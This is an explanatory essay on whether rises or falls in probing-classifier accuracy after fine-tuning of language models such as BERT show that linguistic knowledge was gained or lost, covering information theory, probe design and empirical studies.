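# Do changes in probing accuracy after fine-tuning show that linguistic knowledge was gained or lost?

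## What a probe measures and what fine-tuning changes

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property is usually linguistic, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the words of a sentence are in their normal order. Researchers have built probes since about 2015, mainly because nobody can tell what the numbers inside a neural network represent just by looking at them. Many have also compared probing accuracy before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a narrower task. Accuracy often changes by a few percentage points. The obvious interpretation is that the model learned something about language where accuracy rose and forgot something where it fell, and *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic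 Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) examines how far that interpretation holds.

### Layers, tokens and vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. Much of the research on this question uses BERT, a model from Google. Its smaller version has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), so a ten-token sentence produces 120 vectors, not counting the ones that enter the first layer.

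Some properties belong to a whole sentence, and a probe for them needs a single vector, which pooling derives from the token vectors. BERT puts a special token, CLS (for "classification"), in front of every input, and CLS pooling takes that token's vector and ignores the rest. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. The choice matters because, as Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote, the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. BERT's original training used it only to judge whether one passage follows another. Fine-tuning for sentence classification then trains the model to classify from this vector. Probing it before and after fine-tuning therefore compares a vector that had little to do with the sentence's content with one that has a lot to do with it.

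Most current chat models have no CLS token and work from left to right, so each vector can draw only on earlier tokens. Researchers who probe them tend to read vectors near the end of the text. For instance, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the vectors of the last eight tokens.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In pre-training, a model learns from raw text. BERT was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the surrounding words. Nobody labelled nouns or marked wrong word orders, so anything a probe detects about them in the pre-trained model is a by-product of predicting words.

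Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, adds a small output layer for the new task, and trains the whole network on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be reproduced from the pre-trained model in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google machine for training neural networks. Though short, this training adjusts all of the weights, 110 million of them in the smaller BERT, and only to improve performance on the new task. Nothing in that objective protects information the new task doesn't need, so it makes sense to look for forgetting.

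Five fine-tuning tasks come up repeatedly. The first four below are from the benchmark collection *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), and the last is from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016).

- CoLA: decide whether a string of words is a grammatical English sentence (8,500 training examples, from books and articles on linguistics).
- SST-2: decide whether a sentence from a movie review is positive or negative (67,000 examples).
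- MNLI: decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (393,000 pairs).
- QQP: decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (364,000 pairs).
- SQuAD: find the stretch of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question (over 100,000 questions).

CoLA largely tests syntax, whereas a few strongly worded adjectives, in any order, are often enough to classify an SST-2 example. So a researcher might reasonably expect fine-tuning on CoLA to improve a model's representation of word order and fine-tuning on SST-2 to weaken it.

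### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, an experimenter freezes the model, runs labelled sentences through it, and records the vectors at one layer, pooling them if the labels describe whole sentences. The probe is a classifier that learns to predict the labels from these vectors. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions on sentences not used in training. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve that shows which layer the labels are easiest to predict from.

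The usual classifier is logistic regression, one of the simplest. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. This creates a flat boundary through a 768-dimensional space. Classes that such a boundary can divide without error are called linearly separable. Some researchers use slightly more complex classifiers. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, trained a two-layer neural network on top of a frozen model and kept it weak so that its successes would reflect the vectors it received.

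Part of speech is the classic property to probe for in a single word. A dictionary isn't always enough to identify it, because it can depend on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the examples "love is blind", where "blind" is an adjective, and "greed can blind love", where it is a verb. A probe given only the vector for "blind" can label both correctly only if that vector contains information about the neighbouring words.

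For whole sentences, most fine-tuning studies borrow from the ten tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues published in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). Three of them ask whether someone has tampered with a sentence:

- Bigram shift swaps two adjacent words, as in "What you are doing out there?"
- Semantic odd man out replaces a noun or verb with another, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy".
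- Coordination inversion swaps two clauses, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Half of them are altered, so guessing scores 50 percent. A one-point change in accuracy is 100 test sentences. The highest realistic score is below 100 percent because some altered sentences are still good English, such as "He pulled out the large round onion", where the original had "cork". Human judges scored 98 percent on bigram shift, 81 percent on odd man out and 85 percent on coordination inversion.

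Conneau and colleagues took a high probing score to mean that the model stores the probed property in readable form. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, is more guarded, and points out that the score depends on the model, its training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning helps by holding the last two, which are not properties of the model, fixed. But the same probe can suit one set of representations better than another.

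### Retrained and carried-over probes

After fine-tuning a model, an experimenter can either fit a new probe to the new representations (a retrained probe) or reuse the probe fitted before fine-tuning without changing it (a carried-over probe). The two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except shuffle the 768 positions of every vector in the same way. A carried-over probe would multiply each weight by the wrong number, and its accuracy would collapse. But the shuffle removes no information, so a retrained probe would learn the same weights in the new order and be exactly as accurate as the original was before the shuffle. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), a study of image models that learn several tasks in turn, uses a similar shuffle to argue that forgetting in the representations should be measured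 by comparing the best linear classifiers fitted before and after the new training.

Something similar happens in real models, though less neatly. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), also about image models, carried-over probes lost accuracy after further training, and a linear map between the old and new representations restored most of it. A carried-over probe can also fail for reasons other than learning. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines prompt tuning and prefix tuning, which train extra vectors that accompany the input and leave the language model's weights unchanged. A probe's scores fell from between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original states to between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones, but meaningless padding of the same length caused a similar drop.

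Carried-over probes can also remain accurate when fine-tuning changes a model's representations considerably. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model and one tuned to follow instructions. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one) changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, and some of the rotation was probably in other directions. In the instruction-tuned version of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the carried-over probe's AUC rose from 0.899 to 0.926, while a retrained probe reached 0.951, so the apparent gain from fine-tuning was about twice as large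 with the retrained probe.

A retrained probe is the better test of whether information has survived, but it does not show whether the model can still use that information. A network's later layers also depend on the output of earlier ones, and retraining the probe does not refit those layers. If fine-tuning changes how an earlier layer encodes a property and the later layers do not adapt, a retrained probe will still detect the property even though the model can no longer use it.

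### From "accuracy fell" to "the model forgot"

Written out in full, with a retrained probe, the disputed inference has four premises:

1. After fine-tuning, a probe predicts the property less accurately than a probe of the same kind did before.
2. The fall comes from a change in the representations, and not from chance or from the way the probe happened to train.
3. If a probe of this kind predicts the property less accurately because the representations changed, the vectors it reads contain less information about the property.
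4. If those vectors contain less information about the property, the model has lost some of its knowledge of it.
5. Therefore, the model forgot some of what it knew.

The argument that a model learned something is the same, except that probing accuracy rises instead of falling. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them, and only the first is simply a measurement.

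Premise 2 requires repeated runs, because changing the random seed alone can change the score. Premise 4 generalizes from a few vectors to the entire model, but a probe on the CLS vector at layer twelve can lose accuracy while the vectors of the ordinary tokens, or those at layer eight, still encode the property.

A made-up case shows the problem with premise 3. Suppose a model marks sentences as intact or altered using just two of its 768 numbers, which have the same sign when the sentence is intact and opposite signs when it is altered. The sign of their product then always gives the correct label. But if we plot the two numbers, the sentences form four groups at the corners of a square, with the two intact groups diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line puts more than three corners on the correct side. If the groups are tight and equally large, a linear probe cannot do better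 than 75 percent. If fine-tuning moved the property from a linearly separable arrangement into this one, the probe's accuracy would fall by at least 25 points, even though the model had lost no information about the property.

A fall in probing accuracy shows that fine-tuning removed linguistic knowledge only if nothing else can make accuracy fall. Mosbach and colleagues start from the plausible hypothesis that accuracy would fall if fine-tuning removed linguistic knowledge, but this does not imply the converse. Confusing the two makes the inference from lower accuracy to lost knowledge look safer than it is.

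### Present, readable, used

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the model has the knowledge", which can mean at least three things. The information may be present, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could recover it from the representations. It may be readable, meaning that a simple probe can learn to recover it from a reasonable number of labelled examples. Or the model may use it, meaning that the model's outputs would change if the information changed.

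Probing accuracy measures how readable information is, which theorists formalize as usable information, defined relative to a stated family of classifiers. In the example of the square with four corners, the information is present but a linear probe can't read it. Early probing researchers recognized this difference between present and readable information. Belinkov quotes one group who wrote that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, then corrected this to "not encoded in a useful way".

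A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) suggest that linguistic information can likewise stay available in a fine-tuned model's representations without affecting its final predictions.

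Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that probes can read information from recent models that the models don't use in their answers. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. When the models judged whether statements were true, some of them negated, probes recovered the truth at or near the ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers. When the task was to tell German texts by humans from texts by AI, probes again separated the two well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. Probes could read both properties before and after post-training, so someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the models had learned about truth and forgotten about authorship. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales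 of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, make the general point that a decline in a model's outputs does not imply that the model has lost the underlying information.

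## What theory says a score change can imply

The third premise in the inference from lower accuracy to lost knowledge is that a probe does worse because the vectors contain less information. Under the standard mathematical definition of information, that is almost never the reason. The premise does hold under a newer definition, but only relative to a particular kind of probe.

### Computation cannot add information

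Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and a representation R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before observing R, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If T is one of two equally likely labels, H(T) is 1 bit. R then contains 1 bit of information about T if it fully determines the label, and 0 bits if it is unrelated to the label.

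According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation can increase this quantity. For a sentence X and any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

If f(X) is computed from a sentence X alone, it contains no information about a linguistic property T that X lacks. The pre-trained model and the fine-tuned model are both such functions. So if a probe for word order becomes more accurate after fine-tuning, the model has not acquired information about the test sentences beyond what they already contained. At most, fine-tuning has brought information from the sentence into a vector that lacked it, or made information already in the vector easier for the probe to extract.

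In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues prove the stronger result that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does, provided that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. The vectors cannot contain more than the sentence, by the inequality. Under this assumption, some function, however impractical, also turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the inequality applied to that function implies that the sentence cannot contain more than the vectors. The argument does not depend on how well BERT is trained, so it applies equally before and after fine-tuning.

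If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, and a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about BERT. Real probes are far from perfect. A BERT vector identifies its word, so it cannot contain less information about part of speech than a fixed vector for that word. Yet in Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues measured 0.36 bits of remaining uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, a collection of fixed word vectors. They attribute such impossible results to limited training data. Even training 50 neural networks for each estimate and keeping the best did not produce a measurement of mutual information.

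### Do language models ever discard their input?

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Injectivity was only an assumption for BERT. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it for transformers that work from left to right, as most chat models do. If such a model starts from random weights and is trained by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, with step sizes below 1, then with probability one, any two different prompts that fit into its context have different vectors at their last token.

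The proof considers the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is positive. Random initial weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and gradient descent cannot compress the distribution of possible weights onto it. Fine-tuning only adds more gradient steps, so the argument should cover it as well.

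They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested. They recovered 20-token prompts without error from the vectors GPT-2 computed at each position, taking 28 seconds on average. Their algorithm works one position at a time, trying tokens until the model reproduces the recorded vector.

Taken at face value, this means that fine-tuning cannot remove information about the prompt. If the last-token vector still identifies the whole prompt after fine-tuning, it still determines everything the prompt determines, including whether two words are in the wrong order. When a probe fails, Nikolaou and colleagues write, "it is not because the information is missing".

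The theorem does not cover BERT, which uses context from both directions, or a token in the middle of a text, whose vector cannot depend on later words. It also assumes infinitely precise numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and to Adam, a common training algorithm, but not to training with clipped gradients or low-precision arithmetic. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, no prompts collided at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits.

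A more basic problem is that injectivity is a very weak requirement. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a system that gives every sentence its own serial number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT does, though nobody would say that the serial numbers represent syntax. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, trace the difficulty to mutual information's assumption that the observer already knows the true relationship between sentences and labels. Such an observer has nothing to learn from a model's knowledge of grammar, so mutual information will not detect any linguistic knowledge that fine-tuning adds or removes.

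### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the all-knowing observer with one who must pick a predictor from a stated family V, such as all logistic regressions. They first define the uncertainty that remains for this observer:

Hᵥ(T | R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](T)

In this formula, f[R](T) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after seeing R, and "inf" means the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. Hᵥ(T) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The usable information is the difference:

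Iᵥ(R → T) = Hᵥ(T) − Hᵥ(T | R)

The family has to include predictors that ignore R, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information is the same or less. For logistic regression, the average in the formula is the loss that training minimizes, so an experimenter can estimate usable information from a probe's loss on held-out sentences.

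The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher can't use any of it, so decrypting the message creates usable information. A language model can do the same when it turns words into vectors from which a linear probe can read their parts of speech. Fine-tuning can therefore create or destroy usable information while mutual information stays the same, so it makes sense again to speak of gains and losses.

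Every such statement is relative to V, the chosen family of probes. A loss for linear probes may not be a loss for a small neural network. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, which needs support from outside the theory. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) mentions that linearly decodable information may be related to what a representation does within the larger system, which is one possible reason to choose linear probes. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about networks and doesn't follow from the definition.

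The definition also assumes that the observer finds the best member of the family, which takes data. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. With very few examples, they found that BERT's long vectors made predictions worse because the learner overfitted. Under fairly general conditions, their measure approaches usable information as the number of examples grows. Two studies of the same fine-tuned model can therefore disagree about whether information was lost only because one had more labelled sentences. Another alternative measure, description length, counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe.

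### Gains and losses at the same time

Comparing one probing score from before fine-tuning with one from after can miss information that a representation encodes. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe would do worse with this representation than with word identity alone, and a simple comparison would suggest that the representation adds little.

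Their solution, conditional probing, uses two probes. One receives a baseline B and the representation R side by side. The other receives B and a row of zeros. Subtracting the second score from the first shows what R adds to B, and R pays no penalty for lacking what B already supplies. With log loss as the score, this estimates

Iᵥ(R → T | B) = Hᵥ(T | B) − Hᵥ(T | B, R)

In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues used the input layer as a baseline and found that only the information already available in that layer fades, while information the model derives from context lasts much longer. In ELMo, an older model, using this baseline reduced the drop between the two context layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

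They compared layers, but the method suits fine-tuning just as well, with the pre-trained representation ("old") as the baseline for the fine-tuned one ("new"):

- gain = score with old and new together − score with old alone
- loss = score with old and new together − score with new alone

Before-and-after studies usually report the new score minus the old score, which equals the gain minus the loss. Suppose half the test sentences come from news and half from fiction. The old representation has a number that gives the label for news and is zero for fiction, and the new one has a number that gives the label for fiction and is zero for news. A linear probe scores 75 percent on either representation, since it must guess for half the sentences, so the reported change is zero. But a probe given both numbers can add them and score 100 percent, so there was a gain of 25 points and a loss of 25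 points.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, also argue for measuring in both directions. They fitted maps from one network's representation to another's and checked how well the second network's output layer worked on the mapped representation. Across 12,459 pairs of layers, the map often worked much better in one direction than the other. They tested only image classifiers and leave transformers as an open question.

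### A worked example

Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers. The first is the property T, which is +1 for a sentence in normal word order and −1 for a disturbed one. The second is the topic S, which is +1 for sport and −1 for politics. All four combinations are equally common. A linear probe for T puts its whole weight on the first number and is always right. Fine-tuning then changes the representation (T, S) in one of four ways:

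- Rotated: it becomes (−S, T), a quarter turn.
- Entangled: it becomes (TS, S), where TS is the product of the two.
- Collapsed: it becomes (S, S).
- Shrunk: it becomes (0.05T, S), and each number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise represents everything else about a sentence that affects the two numbers.

| After fine-tuning | Carried-over probe | Retrained logistic regression | Best nonlinear probe |
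|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Entangled | 50% | 50% (best straight line: 75%) | 100% |
| Collapsed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shrunk, with noise | 84% | 84% | 84% |

After the rotation, the carried-over probe measures the topic with its sign reversed, which is unrelated to word order. Retraining the probe moves its weight to the second number and restores perfect accuracy.

The entangled case is the square with four corners again. A nonlinear probe can recover T by multiplying the two numbers, since TS × S = T, but the best straight line gets only three of the four combinations right. Logistic regression doesn't find that line, because it minimizes log loss, not the number of errors. With the weights and constant at zero, the probe gives each label a probability of one half. A small increase in any of them lowers the loss on two combinations and raises it equally on the other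 two, so the loss is flat there. The loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a flat point is its minimum. The usable information for logistic regression is therefore 0 bits, even though the family includes a classifier with 75 percent accuracy.

Real samples are never perfectly balanced. If the imbalance is slight, the fitted weights are tiny but not zero, and the probe correctly classifies exactly those combinations that happen to be over-represented in its training data. On balanced test data it then scores 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on chance.

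Only the collapse removes all the information about T. The injectivity theorem rules out an exact collapse at the last token of a left-to-right model, but not a vector such as (S + 0.000001T, S), which is no more useful to a probe than the collapsed vector if there is any noise.

The shrunk case is a more realistic kind of loss. Before fine-tuning, the same noise would have been harmless, because the values +1 and −1 were 20 standard deviations from the boundary between them. The shrunk values are only one standard deviation away, so the noise puts 16 percent of sentences on the wrong side. No probe can correct these errors, and mutual information falls from 1 bit to about 0.49. Without the noise, all three probes would still be perfect.

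So 50 percent accuracy from a carried-over probe could result from rotation, entanglement or collapse. Retraining a linear probe restores accuracy after rotation, but distinguishing entanglement from collapse requires a nonlinear probe. The same reasoning applies to gains. If a model starts with (TS, S) and fine-tuning turns this into (T, S), the accuracy of a logistic regression rises from 50 to 100 percent, although the representation contains no more information than before.

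### Why rotation does not affect a retrained linear probe

The result for rotation is an instance of a general rule. Suppose that fine-tuning turns every vector h into h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. A change of this kind, called an invertible affine map, can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the space, but it cannot flatten it. Now take any linear probe for the old vectors, with weights w and constant b, so that its score for a vector is w·h + b. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the formulas that convert it into a probe for the new vectors:

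w′ = A⁻ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·t

(A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.) Substituting these into the new probe gives

w′·h′ + b′ = w·A⁻¹(Ah + t) + b − w·A⁻¹t = w·h + b

The converted probe therefore gives every sentence the same score as before. In the rotated example, the formula turns the weights (1, 0) into (0, 1). Because A is invertible, the conversion also works in reverse, so every probe for the new vectors has a counterpart for the old ones. The best accuracy a linear probe can reach is therefore the same for both sets of vectors. The lowest loss it can reach is also the same, as *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) also observes, so the usable information for linear probes does not change either.

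An invertible affine map doesn't change the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, so if that accuracy has really changed, fine-tuning has done something other than apply such a map. Researchers do find rotation when they measure how representations move. Rotation can make a probe trained before fine-tuning much less accurate, but it cannot lower the accuracy of a retrained probe that finds the best boundary.

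### Penalties, rescaling and small samples

Some probes don't find the best boundary. Experimenters often penalize large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data, and the type of penalty determines which changes to the representation leave the probe's score unaffected.

An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation doesn't change. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that logistic regression with this penalty makes the same predictions after any rotation of the data. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which a rotation can change. The quarter turn in the example leaves this sum the same because it only swaps the axes and flips one of them. An eighth of a turn changes the weights from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) and raises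 the L1 penalty by 41 percent. If a rotation spread a property evenly from one coordinate over all 768 in BERT, the L1 penalty would rise almost 28-fold.

This matters most when labelled data is scarce. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate among up to 1,000, the L1 probe had very low error, while the L2 probe's error approached 50 percent. The L1 probe's advantage depends on the property lining up with an axis, so a rotation during fine-tuning could remove the advantage without removing any information.

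L2 penalties have a different weakness, which is that they are sensitive to scale. Yao and colleagues note that fitting with an L2 penalty is unaffected only by changes that preserve distances. If a coordinate shrinks by a factor of 20, its weight has to be 20 times larger to produce the same score, which makes the penalty on that weight 400 times larger.

In the shrunk case without noise, with equally many training examples of each label, a very heavy L2 penalty makes each fitted weight roughly proportional to the average of label times coordinate. That average is 0.05 for the first coordinate. For the second, it is the accidental correlation between word order and topic in the sample, typically around 0.01 in size with 10,000 examples. The probe's score for a sentence is then proportional to 0.05 × 0.05T + 0.01S, or 0.0025T + 0.01S. The topic term is larger, so accuracy falls to 50 percent,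 even though the sign of the first coordinate still gives the right label every time. Before the shrinkage, the score was proportional to T + 0.01S, and the same penalty did not reduce accuracy.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe would solve the problem here because the shrinkage is along a coordinate axis. If the representation were rotated by 45 degrees, however, both coordinates would mix a large topic component with a small word-order component and have the same spread, so rescaling would leave word order as faint as before. Standardizing coordinates therefore makes even an L2 probe sensitive to rotation.

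Without any penalty, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, in infinitely many ways, when the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are training examples. Its test accuracy then depends on which solution the training procedure reaches. Similarly, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that any similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all representations whose vectors have at least as many numbers as the dataset has examples. This is a concern for a study with 2,000 hand-labelled sentences and a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, but not for one with the 100,000 training sentences of Conneau and colleagues and BERT's 768 numbers.

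## Comparisons of the same model before and after fine-tuning

In theory, if the best linear probe becomes less accurate after fine-tuning, something other than rotation or stretching has changed the representations. Researchers began to measure such changes systematically around 2020, when fine-tuning BERT or one of its relatives was the standard way to build a text classifier. The main studies all use retrained probes, yet some report almost no loss of linguistic information and others report enormous losses. Differences in which layers each probe could read explain much of this apparent contradiction.

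### Small changes in BERT

The best evidence for treating probing scores as a measure of knowledge comes from Merchant and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. Dependency parsing means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. They fitted edge probes to each version of the model. An edge probe is a small neural network that receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and labels them, for instance as a noun phrase or as the recipient of an action. For comparison, they probed the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, which do not yet reflect the surrounding words, and a copy of BERT with random weights.

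| Property | BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Without context | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
| Phrases (constituents) | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
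| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing) | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Proto-roles (did a participant act deliberately, and so on) | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relations between nouns | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

The BERT column gives F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed and wrong labels, and the other columns give the change from BERT's score in points. Fine-tuning lowered 21 of the 24 scores, 14 of them by between 0.5 and 3 points. The largest loss, 2.90 points on semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD, is about a fifth of BERT's gain on that property over vectors without context. So the probes can detect a serious lack of information, and fine-tuning did not cause one.

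The parsing model is the strongest evidence that the scores track knowledge. It was trained on syntax, and its score rose by 4.35 points on phrases, a different kind of syntactic label from the ones it was learning to predict. It lost 2.53 points on relations between nouns and more than a point each on coreference and proto-roles, all of which depend more on meaning. A random disturbance of the representations would be unlikely to raise syntactic scores and lower semantic ones. The score for dependencies barely changed, perhaps because it was already above 95.

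Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe, a linear map trained so that the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of steps between the words in the parse tree. Fine-tuning on parsing improved the probe's results from about layer 5 upwards. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD made them slightly worse, mainly in the last layer.

A third method, representational similarity analysis, needs no probe. For 5,000 tokens, the researchers calculated how similar each pair of vectors was in the original BERT and in a fine-tuned version, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They measured similarity by the angle between vectors, which stays the same if all the vectors rotate together, so rotation alone would not lower the correlation. The parsing model began to differ from the original at layer 4 or 5, where the structural probe's results also began to improve. The SQuAD model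 differed little until after layer 7, and the MNLI model still had a correlation of 0.84 in its second-to-last layer. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is a conservative process without catastrophic forgetting, the near-total loss of earlier abilities that can occur when a neural network is trained on something new.

That conclusion seems right for BERT as a whole, but the individual scores are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Fine-tuning again from the same starting point can change a score by about 0.7 points, and 13 of the 24 changes are no larger. In the similarity analysis, BERT's representations also changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The edge probes used no MNLI or SQuAD text, so they may have tested BERT on the kind of text where it changed least.

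### Large losses in the upper layers

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found much larger effects in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (which is pre-trained to predict a text's tokens in shuffled order) on six GLUE tasks. They then trained a separate linear probe on each layer to predict each word's part of speech, place in a phrase, or semantic category.

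BERT's scores generally held steady until about layer 9, although after fine-tuning on MNLI they began to fall between layers 5 and 7. RoBERTa and XLNet began to lose accuracy at layer 5. In their upper layers, the drop exceeded 35 percent in RoBERTa and 70 percent in XLNet, far too much to be due to chance.

Yet the same study contains evidence that the networks as a whole lost very little. Durrani and colleagues also trained a probe on all 9,984 numbers that a model computes for a word (768 in the input layer and in each of the 12 layers above it). They ranked these numbers by the probe's weights and fitted new probes to only the top or bottom 5 percent. With the top 5 percent, XLNet's part-of-speech accuracy fell from 96.5 to 94.7 percent after fine-tuning on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. With the bottom 5 percent, accuracy fell from 91.2 to 10.3 percent. For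 RoBERTa after SST-2, the top group's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 95.6 percent and the bottom group's from 95.3 to 60.4. In BERT, neither group's accuracy fell by more than a point after any task.

Before fine-tuning, even the neurons that the probe weighted least carried information about a word's part of speech. After fine-tuning, many of those neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet no longer did, but a probe with access to the whole network lost less than 2 points of accuracy.

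The ranking is somewhat fragile. The probes used an elastic net, a combination of L1 and L2 penalties, so a rotation alone could change which neurons rank at the top or bottom. Durrani and colleagues also describe linguistic information as moving to lower layers, because more of the top neurons were there after fine-tuning. But the top group has a fixed size, so if upper-layer neurons stop being informative, lower-layer neurons will take their places even if the lower-layer neurons have not changed. If lower layers had taken over information from above, one would expect some of them to match or exceed their original scores, but no layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa or XLNet models did.

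Durrani and colleagues tested whether the tasks need this information by removing either the top six or the bottom six layers from each network. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 86.4 percent in full, 84.4 without the top layers and 61.6 without the bottom ones. BERT scored 84.0 in full, 81.2 without the top layers and 78.4 without the bottom ones. The researchers' explanation is that the linguistic knowledge RoBERTa needs is in its lower layers, while BERT also has it in its higher layers.

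This would connect probing scores with what models can do, as the knowledge reading requires, but it is weak evidence. Removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining layers a kind of input they never received in pre-training, which would hurt performance even if linguistic knowledge didn't matter. The pattern also does not hold on QNLI, where XLNet and BERT each lost 7.4 points without their bottom layers, although probing had shown linguistic information to be much more concentrated in those layers in XLNet.

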